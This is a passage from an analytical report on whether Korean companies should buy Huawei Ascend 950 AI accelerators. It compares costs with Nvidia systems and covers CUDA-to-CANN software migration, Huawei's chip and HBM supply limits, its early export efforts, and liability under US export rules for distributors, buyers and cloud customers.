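At 80,000 yuan each, the 22 cards cost about $264,000, and three servers to hold them might add an assumed $150,000. With electricity and cooling calculated as above, the five-year total is about $650,000. An eight-chip Nvidia server, at an assumed price of $500,000, comes to about $680,000 over the same period. The 4% saving, about $30,000, is well within the error of the assumptions and would pay one engineer for about two months.

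Here the result depends on the card price. Above roughly 88,000 yuan per card, Nvidia is cheaper even before counting software work. At the early 2026 price of 60,000 yuan, Huawei's cards save about $93,000 for every eight B200s they replace. But the cost of software work is largely fixed, so a small buyer cannot spread it over enough cards. With the software team assumed for the SuperPod, a company would need about 1,200 cards at 60,000 yuan each to recover that cost.

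The 950PR is a poor bargain for decode, because matching one B200's memory bandwidth takes nearly six cards. Those cards cost about $68,000, slightly more than one-eighth of the assumed Nvidia server's price, and they still need servers to run in.

Air cooling can also make the smaller systems cheaper to trial. The Atlas 850E, an air-cooled system of up to 96 cards, can go into a conventional server room without a liquid-cooling refit, according to 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*.

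### Moving programs from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, a free software library. The framework breaks a model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and passes each to a kernel, a small routine written for the chip. Kernels for Nvidia's chips come from CUDA and the libraries built on it, while those for Huawei's come from CANN.

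Huawei provides an adapter that lets PyTorch call CANN. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has an Ascend plug-in. A company that runs a popular open model through these tools may only have to install different software, change a few settings and test the results.

The work grows when a company has written its own kernels. Custom kernels often combine several operations into one, so that the chip fetches data from memory once instead of several times. A CUDA kernel does not run on an Ascend chip, which has separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic and different on-chip memory. An engineer has to rewrite the kernel, decide when each piece of data moves, and keep both kinds of unit busy.

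Checking the output takes skill too. Two chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so small discrepancies are normal, and engineers have to tell harmless ones from bugs. They also have to replace the library that passes data between chips and adapt the tools that monitor the cluster.

Poorly tuned software may cost more than engineers' salaries. It can waste about two-thirds of what a cluster could deliver, as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's training runs showed. On an $87 million system, that loss would far exceed the $5 million assumed for engineers.

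Experienced people are also much easier to find for CUDA than for CANN. 송 (2026), in *딥시크, 화웨이 어센드용 오픈소스 도구로 쿠다 장벽 겨냥…엔비디아 성능 비교는 빠졌다*, cites two counts of CUDA developers, about 4 million and more than 7.5 million, which were made using different methods. For CANN, 中财网 reports only that outsiders now make up more than 61% of developers. That share suggests a growing community but doesn't show how large it is or how many of its members work in Korea.

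### Whether the software gap is closing

Huawei's software gap with Nvidia is closing, at least for companies that use DeepSeek's models or have engineering skills similar to DeepSeek's. Nvidia's CUDA software had been one reason large Chinese companies preferred its chips, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*. By March 2026, RTHK's sources said, Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely than earlier Huawei chips, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA.

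DeepSeek's V4 model was a more concrete test. 송 reports that the preview released in April supported Ascend, and that SemiAnalysis found CANN was the only software besides CUDA that could run V4 on its first day. This matters to a buyer because an AI service loses customers if it has to wait months for each new model. Huawei also says that V4-Flash, the lighter version, was partly trained on its chips. Training a model is a harder test than running a finished one, so this claim would be stronger evidence if Huawei had said how much of the training was done on them.

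On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released free, open-source tools for the Ascend 950, which Huawei helped it develop. DeepGEMM-Ascend handles matrix multiplication in 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats. DeepEP-Ascend moves data between chips running mixture-of-experts models. Other tools cover memory access, data selection and attention over long texts.

DeepSeek designed each tool as a counterpart to one it had already made for Nvidia's chips. DeepGEMM-Ascend, for example, uses the same programming interface as the original, so a program that calls it can keep most of its code while the library chooses the right kernel. Companies that already use DeepSeek's libraries therefore have much less code to rewrite, but the tools do little for a company with its own CUDA kernels.

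Those companies may gain more from TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Researchers at Peking University created it, and DeepSeek had used it for about a year. Programmers describe how to divide a calculation into blocks, and the compiler works out much of the scheduling and synchronisation. The September update added native support for the Ascend 950. Because TileLang also supports Nvidia's chips, engineers can reuse more of their code, though they will probably still have to tune it for each chip.

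The release left the main cost questions open. DeepSeek and Huawei optimised the tools on a system of 128 chips, an eighth of the largest SuperPod on sale, and DeepSeek said that some test cases came close to the hardware's limits. That suggests the tools use the chip efficiently, but it doesn't show that the chip is fast. The release included no comparison with Nvidia, although DeepSeek has separately published the B200 results used above. 송 does not report how many hours of work the tools save, which a Korean company would need to know for its budget.

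DeepSeek's prices do not show whether the system costs a quarter as much. The company had said it expected to cut the price of its Pro model sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in volume, according to 东方财富网's *华为业界最大规模超节点真机首次亮相* (2026). In August it instead raised its prices several-fold, according to the headline of Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). The increase came a month before Huawei announced that the supernodes had entered commercial use, so it does not disprove the forecast. Prices also depend on demand, and DeepSeek can charge more when computing power is scarce, whatever its costs.

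DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference (TrendForce, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs*, 2026). An order that large shows confidence in the software, but it isn't evidence that the chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, because US export controls keep DeepSeek from freely buying Nvidia's best products.

### Lock-in with Huawei and with Nvidia

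Korean companies that use Nvidia are already locked in to some degree. Their programs depend on CUDA, and Nvidia also sells network switches, complete systems and the links inside its racks. Like a SuperPod, an NVL72 rack works as one machine only with its maker's own interconnect. A customer would therefore depend on the supplier with either system, but one supplier would be easier to leave than the other.

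An Nvidia customer can buy servers from many manufacturers, rent the same chips from many cloud companies, hire from a large pool of engineers and sell used hardware. In Korea, a Huawei customer would have two known distributors and probably couldn't resell a SuperPod. If the purchase turned out badly, the customer might have to write off most of the $87 million. The five-year example doesn't include that risk.

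Having several sellers does not necessarily lower the price for a customer when one company makes the chips. In China Mobile's August tender, two server makers won one lot at about 323,000 yuan per card, and two others won the second at about 369,000. Prices within each lot were almost identical. All four sold systems built on Huawei's processors, which probably left them little room to compete on price. Korean distributors would be in a similar position.

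Some parts of a SuperPod tie the customer to Huawei more than others. In China Mobile's order, the systems are connected by Ethernet switches, which follow an open standard, and China Mobile buys other storage through separate tenders. A Korean company could insist on getting its storage and the switches between systems from other suppliers, then keep them if it replaced the accelerators. It could not do this with the UnifiedBus network inside the SuperPod, or with cabinets and cooling built around Huawei's boards.

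Lock-in costs most when the supplier raises its prices, and Huawei's rose quickly in 2026. A company that had finished moving to CANN in July and wanted more 950DTs in September would have faced quotes 20 to 50% higher, and no other supplier made compatible chips. Nvidia's customers also faced an increase, though apparently a smaller one. A Korean buyer can limit the risk by agreeing on prices for later expansions and spare parts before signing the first contract, and by keeping its programs able to run on Nvidia's chips. Paying for two sets of software, however, uses up part of whatever the hardware saved.

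## Whether Huawei can make enough chips to export

Huawei can make enough chips to supply a few systems to Korea, but not enough to meet demand in China and also compete widely with Nvidia abroad. The most detailed estimate puts its 2026 output at about 1.5 million Ascend chips. Only about 320,000 of them are 950DTs, the chip in the Atlas 950 SuperPod, and a 1,024-chip system would take 0.3% of those. Eric Xu said in September that Chinese customers come first and that very few chips go abroad. Huawei offered Ascend chips in other foreign countries before Korea, but no large sale abroad has become public.

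### Making processors without the newest machines

Huawei designs its processors and relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls have kept them out of China, so SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds time and cost, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip.

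SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, an American research institute. The process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. TrendForce (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that N+3's repeated lithography passes probably also reduce its yield, the share of chips that work.

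Larger chips have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. The same formula gives 18% for each of the two 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon, or dies, in the older Ascend 910C, and 35% for each of the two 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to get more working chips from each wafer.

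At a 35% yield, a standard wafer would provide about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making the 1.07 million chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's total capacity for chips of this class at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck. Even if the yield were a third of the assumed rate, Huawei would need less than a fifth of that capacity.

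Huawei executive Richard Yu has described a tighter situation, conceding that China's advanced production lines cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, 罗 (2026) reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The SemiAnalysis figure covers every SMIC process of the 7-nanometre class or better, and N+3 may account for only a small part of it. Huawei's phone chips need similar production lines, and so does its Chinese competitor Cambricon, which aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

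SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC. A chip that reached Korea in December 2026 would have entered production around April. Huawei is building its own factories, which could eventually rival SMIC's, but chips started there after a Korean customer signed a contract would still take most of a year to arrive.

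Linking more chips together does not relieve this shortage. Xu told Li (2026), in *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, that Huawei can overcome China's manufacturing limits "only by relying on super nodes and clusters." But a customer who needs two 950DTs to do the work of one Nvidia B200, as in DeepSeek's decode test at 64 users per chip, uses twice as many chips from a limited supply.

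### Who makes the "self-developed" memory

High-bandwidth memory is probably the tighter limit. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate production. Chinese companies began making it in quantity only recently.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports that Huawei announced its own memory in September 2025 and presented it as a competitor to the Korean products. "Self-developed" seems to describe the memory's design more than its manufacturing. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei worked with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to develop both HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. Huawei does not appear to have said who makes the dies.

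HiBL 1.0 may not be high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM. Huawei also started making the chip when CXMT could supply plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. But the Reuters price report from March described one version of the 950PR with ordinary memory and a more expensive one with HBM.

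The 950DT needs true high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects this to come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, and smugglers. It assumes that Huawei is building the 96 GB version of the chip, which has four 24 GB stacks. The same amount of memory can supply 1.5 times as many 96 GB chips as 144 GB chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China because the US restricted sales to the country in December 2024, including sales by Korean manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks by rushing to buy before the rules took effect. Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, according to Wccftech. Huawei's earlier chips therefore depended heavily on Korean memory.

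Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Most of it is an older type that suits the 910C but not the 950DT, so Huawei cannot use that part to build more of the new SuperPods.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The number of Ascend chips will grow more slowly than HBM supply if each new generation needs more memory. The next SuperPod has 4,096 chips and one petabyte of HBM, according to TechNode. That is about 244 GB per chip, two and a half times the 950DT's 96 GB.

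### How many Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |
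| **Total** | **1,500,000** | |

About a third of these chips would depend on foreign HBM. The estimate of smuggled HBM is the least reliable. Epoch AI derived it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of the total, the 750,000 figure for the 950PR, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

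An earlier plan was much smaller. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, including dies already in storage (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Each chip uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. Without that conversion, the headline numbers from the two estimates seem to nearly agree.

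Huawei's expected revenue is also a reason for some caution about how many chips it will make. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. A 950PR cost 60,000 yuan (about $8,900) at the start of the year, so 750,000 of them would bring in $6.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT, so 320,000 would add $6.4 billion. The total is more than $13 billion without any 910Cs. The difference may be because large customers pay less or some of the revenue will arrive in 2027, but output could also fall well short of 1.5 million.

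Epoch AI converts chip numbers into Nvidia H100 equivalents and estimates 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4%. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share reaches 6%. Huawei could not threaten Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2026 even if it exported every chip it made.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them in China. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 for the same year, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, four times Kessler's maximum.

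Part of the gap may arise because Kessler spoke of production capacity, while Huawei was also using a stockpile of more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, which it had obtained despite export controls. A forecast of Chinese production would exclude these. Kessler seems to have been right about where the chips would go. The error about their number is a reason to distrust low official figures, but Huawei now has fewer TSMC dies left to make up for weak production at home.

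### What Huawei said about demand in China

The September reports of a shortage trace back to Xu's answers to journalists during Huawei Connect in Shanghai, which 梁 (2026) summarized on Huxiu in *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*. Asked about taking the 950 SuperPod overseas, Xu said that Ascend was still far from meeting demand in China, so Huawei had no plan for a full expansion abroad. Xu added that a few countries needed the chips badly, and that Huawei had run tests and supplied them in very small quantities.

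Xu also said that Huawei gives priority to Chinese customers who urgently need computing power, and that its overseas business serves the few customers who cannot buy chips elsewhere or who insist on another option. Korea fits the last description, judging by Balian Wang's pitch in Seoul. Huawei could therefore have shelved its global rollout, as Shilov reported, and still launch in Korea, provided the launch is small.

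Xu's answers also make it unclear how soon Korea could get a SuperPod. He said that systems based on the 950DT were still being tested and that volume supply should begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei had announced at the conference that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use. Both statements can be true if a few customers were already paying for early systems, but a Korean company that ordered a SuperPod for the fourth quarter would have wanted it before Huawei could supply its Chinese customers in volume. Xu said that even the 950PR, which Huawei had been making since the spring, had reached the market only in modest numbers.

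Chinese demand is large enough to absorb all the chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek's reported plan for 160,000 950DTs and China Mobile's order for 20,480 cards, probably also 950DTs, would together take 56% of the 950DTs Huawei is estimated to make in 2026, although some deliveries may fall in 2027. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, expects China to have six or seven leading AI laboratories within two years and considers about 200,000 chips a suitable size for a training cluster. If each laboratory built one such cluster, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips in total, about four times Huawei's likely 2026 output of 950DTs.

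Liao has an interest in forecasting strong demand, but buyers' behaviour broadly supports the forecast. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the older 910C had sold out there by late August and that Huawei was able to raise prices sharply. Nvidia is doing little to ease the shortage. Its licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to 罗, and it left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its next forecast.

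Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide in about 2029, and somewhat later in China. A Korean company that buys in 2026 can therefore expect to compete with Chinese customers for chips every time it expands, until at least the end of the decade.

### What one SuperPod would take from the supply

By comparison with these Chinese orders, a SuperPod for Korea is small.

| Size of one system | Share of all 1.5 million Ascends | Share of 320,000 950DTs | Share of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM |
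|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 chips, the largest now listed | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 8,192 chips, as announced in 2025 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

If Huawei made all 320,000 of the year's 950DTs in the second half, it would take about 14 hours to make 1,024 chips and a little under five days to make 8,192. Even if the true output is half of Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei could spare one or several 1,024-chip systems without Chinese customers noticing much. Twenty such systems would take 6% of the year's 950DTs, as much as the China Mobile order, and Huawei would find that hard to justify to customers who were already waiting.

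The 950PR is easier to export because it probably doesn't use scarce HBM. A thousand of them would be 0.13% of estimated 2026 output. That favours a Korean launch based on single cards and small inference servers.

### Whether Korea is the first market outside China

By December 2025, Huawei had already been trying to sell Ascend chips outside China and Korea for months. Some coverage still treats Korea as the first place where Huawei competes with Nvidia outside China. Zuhair, for instance, described Wang's announcement that month as a move beyond the Chinese market.

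In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026. Teo's office withdrew the statement within about a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering low thousands of the older Ascend 910B. Bloomberg reported no completed deals, and none seems to have become public since.

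Malaysia returned to the idea in 2026. In September it was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. The state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which would use the 910C rather than the 950, as Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted that the number of chips was unclear and the government had not announced a supplier.

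Huawei was also bidding to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was working on a rival offer, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story. If Malaysia goes ahead with Huawei's chips, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones.

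None of these offers is known to have led to a large sale. Xu's statement shows that some chips had reached foreign customers by September 2026, but the summary of the roundtable doesn't name the countries or the chips they received. Korea could be one of them, although the question put to Winston Jiang in Seoul two months later suggests it isn't.

Korea is one of the first foreign markets where Huawei has publicly announced sales of Ascend 950 hardware. Huawei's preparations there, which include distributors, technical training and a target quarter, seem to be the most advanced of any reported abroad. But Korea may not be the first foreign market even for this chip. Huawei showed the Atlas 950 in Barcelona in March, and TrendForce, in its account of the December 2025 announcement, also mentioned a Malaysian launch in 2026.

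### Why export during a shortage

Exporting now could be the start of a long-term commitment. Korean companies need time to adapt their software to CANN and train engineers, and distributors need time to learn to repair the systems. If Huawei waited until supply caught up around 2029, potential customers would spend another three years writing programs for Nvidia's chips. Huawei could accept a small loss of sales in China now to have a working business in Korea when it has more chips to sell. The contracts with distributors fit this explanation, since Huawei would hardly need them for one or two installations.

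Huawei may instead want a showcase. A working SuperPod in South Korea, a rich US military ally with a strong chip industry, would help it persuade governments in Malaysia, Egypt or the Gulf to buy its systems. One SuperPod would be enough, and signing distributors and training their staff costs little compared with reserving thousands of chips.

The price a Korean customer pays would help to distinguish the two. To match Nvidia's total cost in the five-year example, Huawei would have to sell a 1,024-chip SuperPod for about $19 million, but China Mobile appears to be paying about $87 million. As long as Chinese customers are waiting, each system sold to Korea at the lower price costs Huawei up to $68 million in lost revenue. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in a year, so it could afford one or two such sales as advertising, but they would be a poor basis for a regular business.

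The showcase explanation fits the evidence better for 2026 and early 2027. Xu described very small quantities and a firm preference for Chinese customers, and no report from Korea mentions chips reserved for later orders. Repeat orders, a published delivery schedule or a stock of spare parts in Korea would point to a longer commitment. A buyer can test Huawei's intentions before signing by asking for guaranteed delivery dates for a second system, with a penalty if Huawei sends those chips to a Chinese customer instead.

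## Whether using the chips in Korea could break US export rules

Using an Ascend 950 in South Korea would probably break US export rules as the US government interprets them. The May 2025 guidance from BIS, the US export control office, applies to all Chinese chips above a certain level of performance. It does not name the Ascend 950, but both the 950PR and the 950DT exceed that level. BIS is not known to have punished anyone, in Korea or elsewhere, for using an Ascend chip. The risk is clearest for distributors and companies that buy the hardware, and less certain for cloud customers. Korean law does not appear to stop a private company from buying the chips.

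### How US rules can apply to a Chinese chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to American goods and to some goods made abroad. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive such goods unless the sender has a licence. The US government added Huawei to the list on 16 May 2019, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), which settled a case against a company that had supplied Huawei. The list restricts what Huawei can receive but does not by itself forbid anyone to buy from Huawei, so Korean companies could keep buying its network equipment and storage.

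The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS widened the version that applies to Huawei in August 2020, in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Since then, a supplier has needed a licence for a foreign-made product if the supplier knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction and a major piece of equipment in the factory that made the product is itself a product of certain American technology or software. Such equipment counts if the factory uses it at any stage of production, including inspection and testing, and an advanced chip factory can hardly avoid using some.

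Whether this rule applies depends on how a factory makes the product, not on what it contains. In August 2020 a Bosch employee told managers that the company's sensors were unaffected as long as they had less than 25% American content, which is the test under a different rule. Over the next four years Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software without a licence. A Korean company could make the same mistake about an Ascend chip, which may have no American parts.

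General Prohibition 10 extends liability to people who handle the goods later, even if they took no part in the original violation. It forbids buying, ordering, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, used to run export administration at the Commerce Department.

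BIS traces the likely violation for Ascend chips to their production in China, when Huawei sends its design files to the factory and the factory sends finished chips back. BIS considers it highly probable that both steps needed a licence. If nobody had one, anyone who later uses the chips knowing this can be liable, even in a country where the chips could otherwise be sent without a licence.

### The guidance of May 2025

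BIS applied this reasoning to AI chips on 13 May 2025 in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. It listed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as presumptively restricted and said the list was not exhaustive. The guidance covers any chip in export category 3A090, the category for advanced AI chips, if the company that developed or produced it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It also covers boards and servers that contain such chips.

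Anyone planning to buy or use the chips should ask the supplier to confirm two authorisations, one to send the production technology to the factory and another to send the finished chips back. BIS warned that companies without authorisation risk fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges.

BIS made one exception, which is that it will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. A Korean laboratory that measures the speed of a 950PR and publishes the results would have a good claim to this exception. A company that runs its customer-service chatbot on four cards for three months would have a much weaker claim, even if it calls the project a trial. A small first purchase is therefore not automatically safe in law, even if it makes commercial sense for a cautious Korean buyer.

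BIS was initially less careful in the press release that accompanied the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Commerce Department later replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models, The Japan Times reported.

The change mainly affects the burden of proof. The first version treated every use as a violation, while the second allows for cases where BIS had authorised the chip's production or the user did not know of a violation. BIS kept the guidance itself, including the presumption against the three listed chips.

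### Whether the Ascend 950 is covered

The guidance does not name the Ascend 950, but its description of the chips it covers includes it. Huawei announced the chip four months after BIS issued the guidance. In November 2025 the list of named chips still contained only the original three, and BIS does not appear to have added the 950 since.

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and taking the highest result. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more is in category 3A090. The 950PR on the Atlas 350 card performs 425 trillion FP16 operations per second, so it scores 425 × 16 = 6,800. The 950DT in the Atlas 650E server also scores 6,800, and the faster versions of both chips reach about 7,800.

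Nvidia's H20 scores 2,368, so any chip with slightly more than twice its FP16 rate crosses the threshold. Huawei's claim in Korea that the 950PR has 2.87 times the H20's arithmetic speed would contradict any argument that the chip is too slow for the guidance to apply.

BIS has also kept the legal basis for the guidance. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The rule formally repealed most of a Biden-era framework that BIS had never enforced. But it kept the worldwide scope of a second foreign direct product rule, for advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Ascend chip can therefore still be subject to the EAR after it reaches Korea.

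In meetings with industry after the guidance came out, BIS officials took an even broader view. Lichtenbaum reports that they would treat most activities connected with a restricted Chinese chip as raising an issue under General Prohibition 10. Their examples included providing updates for software that supports the chip's use and supplying a part that another company builds into a server with such a chip.

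### The penalties, and who has paid them

For a civil violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The dollar figure is from January 2025, and BIS adjusts it for inflation every year. The criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

Losing export privileges could hurt a Korean company more than a fine. A company under a denial order cannot take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others cannot do so with it. Nvidia's accelerators are subject to the EAR, as are many of the machines that Korean chipmakers use. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order lasting up to 180 days without hearing the company first, if it considers this necessary to prevent an imminent or continuing violation.

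The known enforcement cases involving Huawei concern sales to the company. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over unlicensed sales to Huawei, according to BIS (2026). The penalty was about half the value of the sales and roughly a quarter of the maximum fine. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, received a $300 million penalty in April 2023, also for unlicensed sales to Huawei. Both cases show that BIS pursues large companies with overseas operations, and Bosch's sales went through German subsidiaries. Neither case tested whether General Prohibition 10 applies to a customer that buys a chip from Huawei and uses it.

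### A Korean distributor

A distributor is the most exposed of the Korean companies because nearly everything it does with the hardware is on the list of prohibited acts. It orders the cards from Huawei, then stores, transports, sells and services them. It could be at risk even before the first delivery, because a related provision cited by Lichtenbaum also prohibits negotiations to facilitate these acts. Sales meetings, price quotes and signing a supply contract could all count as such negotiations.

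The distributor's legal exposure depends on whether it can show that BIS authorised the chips' production. Huawei has not said publicly that it has such authorisation, and BIS is unlikely to have granted it for chips meant to replace Nvidia's. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, none of the standard licence exceptions applies, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver. Selling the hardware under a Korean brand name, which Huawei Korea was considering in July, would not change the chips' classification.

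A distributor that sends a failed card back to Huawei for repair would need a licence under the ordinary Entity List rules, because Huawei would be receiving an item subject to the EAR. The distributor would need the licence regardless of what it knew about the chip's production. If a contract requires the customer to return faulty boards, this risk would become part of routine maintenance.

BIS does not appear to have charged any distributor, in Korea or elsewhere, over Ascend chips. A distributor with no American suppliers, customers or bank accounts would have less to fear, but few Korean technology distributors are in that position.

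### A company that buys a SuperPod

The buyer's position is similar, but the sums are larger. China Mobile appears to be paying $87 million for a 1,024-chip system. Twice that transaction value is $174 million, and a fine in the same proportion as Bosch's would be about $43 million. The $43 million figure is only an illustration, because BIS also considers how serious the conduct was, whether the company disclosed it and how good its compliance programme is. The bank that finances the purchase may also face penalties, since the rules prohibit financing too.

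If the buyer asks Huawei for the two authorisations and Huawei cannot produce them, the buyer has even more reason to believe that a violation occurred. If the buyer avoids asking, BIS can argue that the buyer deliberately ignored an obvious risk, which the regulations treat as evidence of knowledge. A warranty from Huawei that the chips are lawful might help the buyer recover its losses, but it would not bind BIS.

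American suppliers may react before BIS does. Lichtenbaum advises US companies to consider checking whether their customers use restricted Chinese chips and asking them to confirm that they comply. A company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch made a similar check, writing to ask whether the products would go to Huawei. It failed to stop Bosch only because Bosch gave the wrong answer. A Korean SuperPod owner could receive such letters from its database vendor or server maker, and lose support if it answered truthfully.

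The November 2026 rule also complicates renting out spare capacity. It requires a licence when advanced chips go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or when an existing data centre starts to give them that much access. A 1,024-chip SuperPod has about 8 million points, so one system would stay under the limit and two could exceed it. BIS designed the rule for American chips, but its wording also seems to cover Ascends if they are subject to the EAR.

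Companies in China already run a large number of Ascend chips, and none is known to have been penalized for it, which may give buyers some reassurance. But a Korean company that buys Nvidia systems every year has much more to lose than many of those companies, because they are already cut off from Nvidia's best products and BIS has less to threaten them with.

### A company that rents Ascend computing

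For a cloud customer, the main uncertainty is whether renting time on a chip counts as "using" it. The guidance lists "use" without defining it. Renting is use in the ordinary sense, because the customer's program runs on the chip, and it would probably also qualify under the officials' broad reading.

The customer has two reasonable replies. First, the regulations define "use", for controls on technology, as operation, installation, maintenance and repair, all of which the cloud company does. Second, BIS has treated remote computing as different from handling hardware. It concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. But those opinions concerned whether the provider was exporting something,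 and did not settle what a customer may do under General Prohibition 10.

The November rule narrows the older position for Chinese companies that rent American chips, which is the reverse of the Korean case. It does not directly forbid a Korean company from renting Chinese chips, but it makes the general argument that remote access falls outside export control less reliable.

A very broad reading of "use" could cover anyone who sends a question to DeepSeek's chatbot, because DeepSeek runs its models partly on Ascend chips. These people often have no way to find out whether they are using one. BIS is unlikely to pursue them, and a court might hesitate to accept a reading that made them all potential offenders. A company that signs a contract for a named Ascend 950 cluster differs from these users because it knows which chip it is paying for.

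Cloud customers risk smaller fines than buyers do. A rental worth $1 million could lead to a civil fine of up to $2 million per violation. A denial order, however, would harm a cloud customer as much as a buyer. No cloud customer is known to have received either penalty over Ascend chips.

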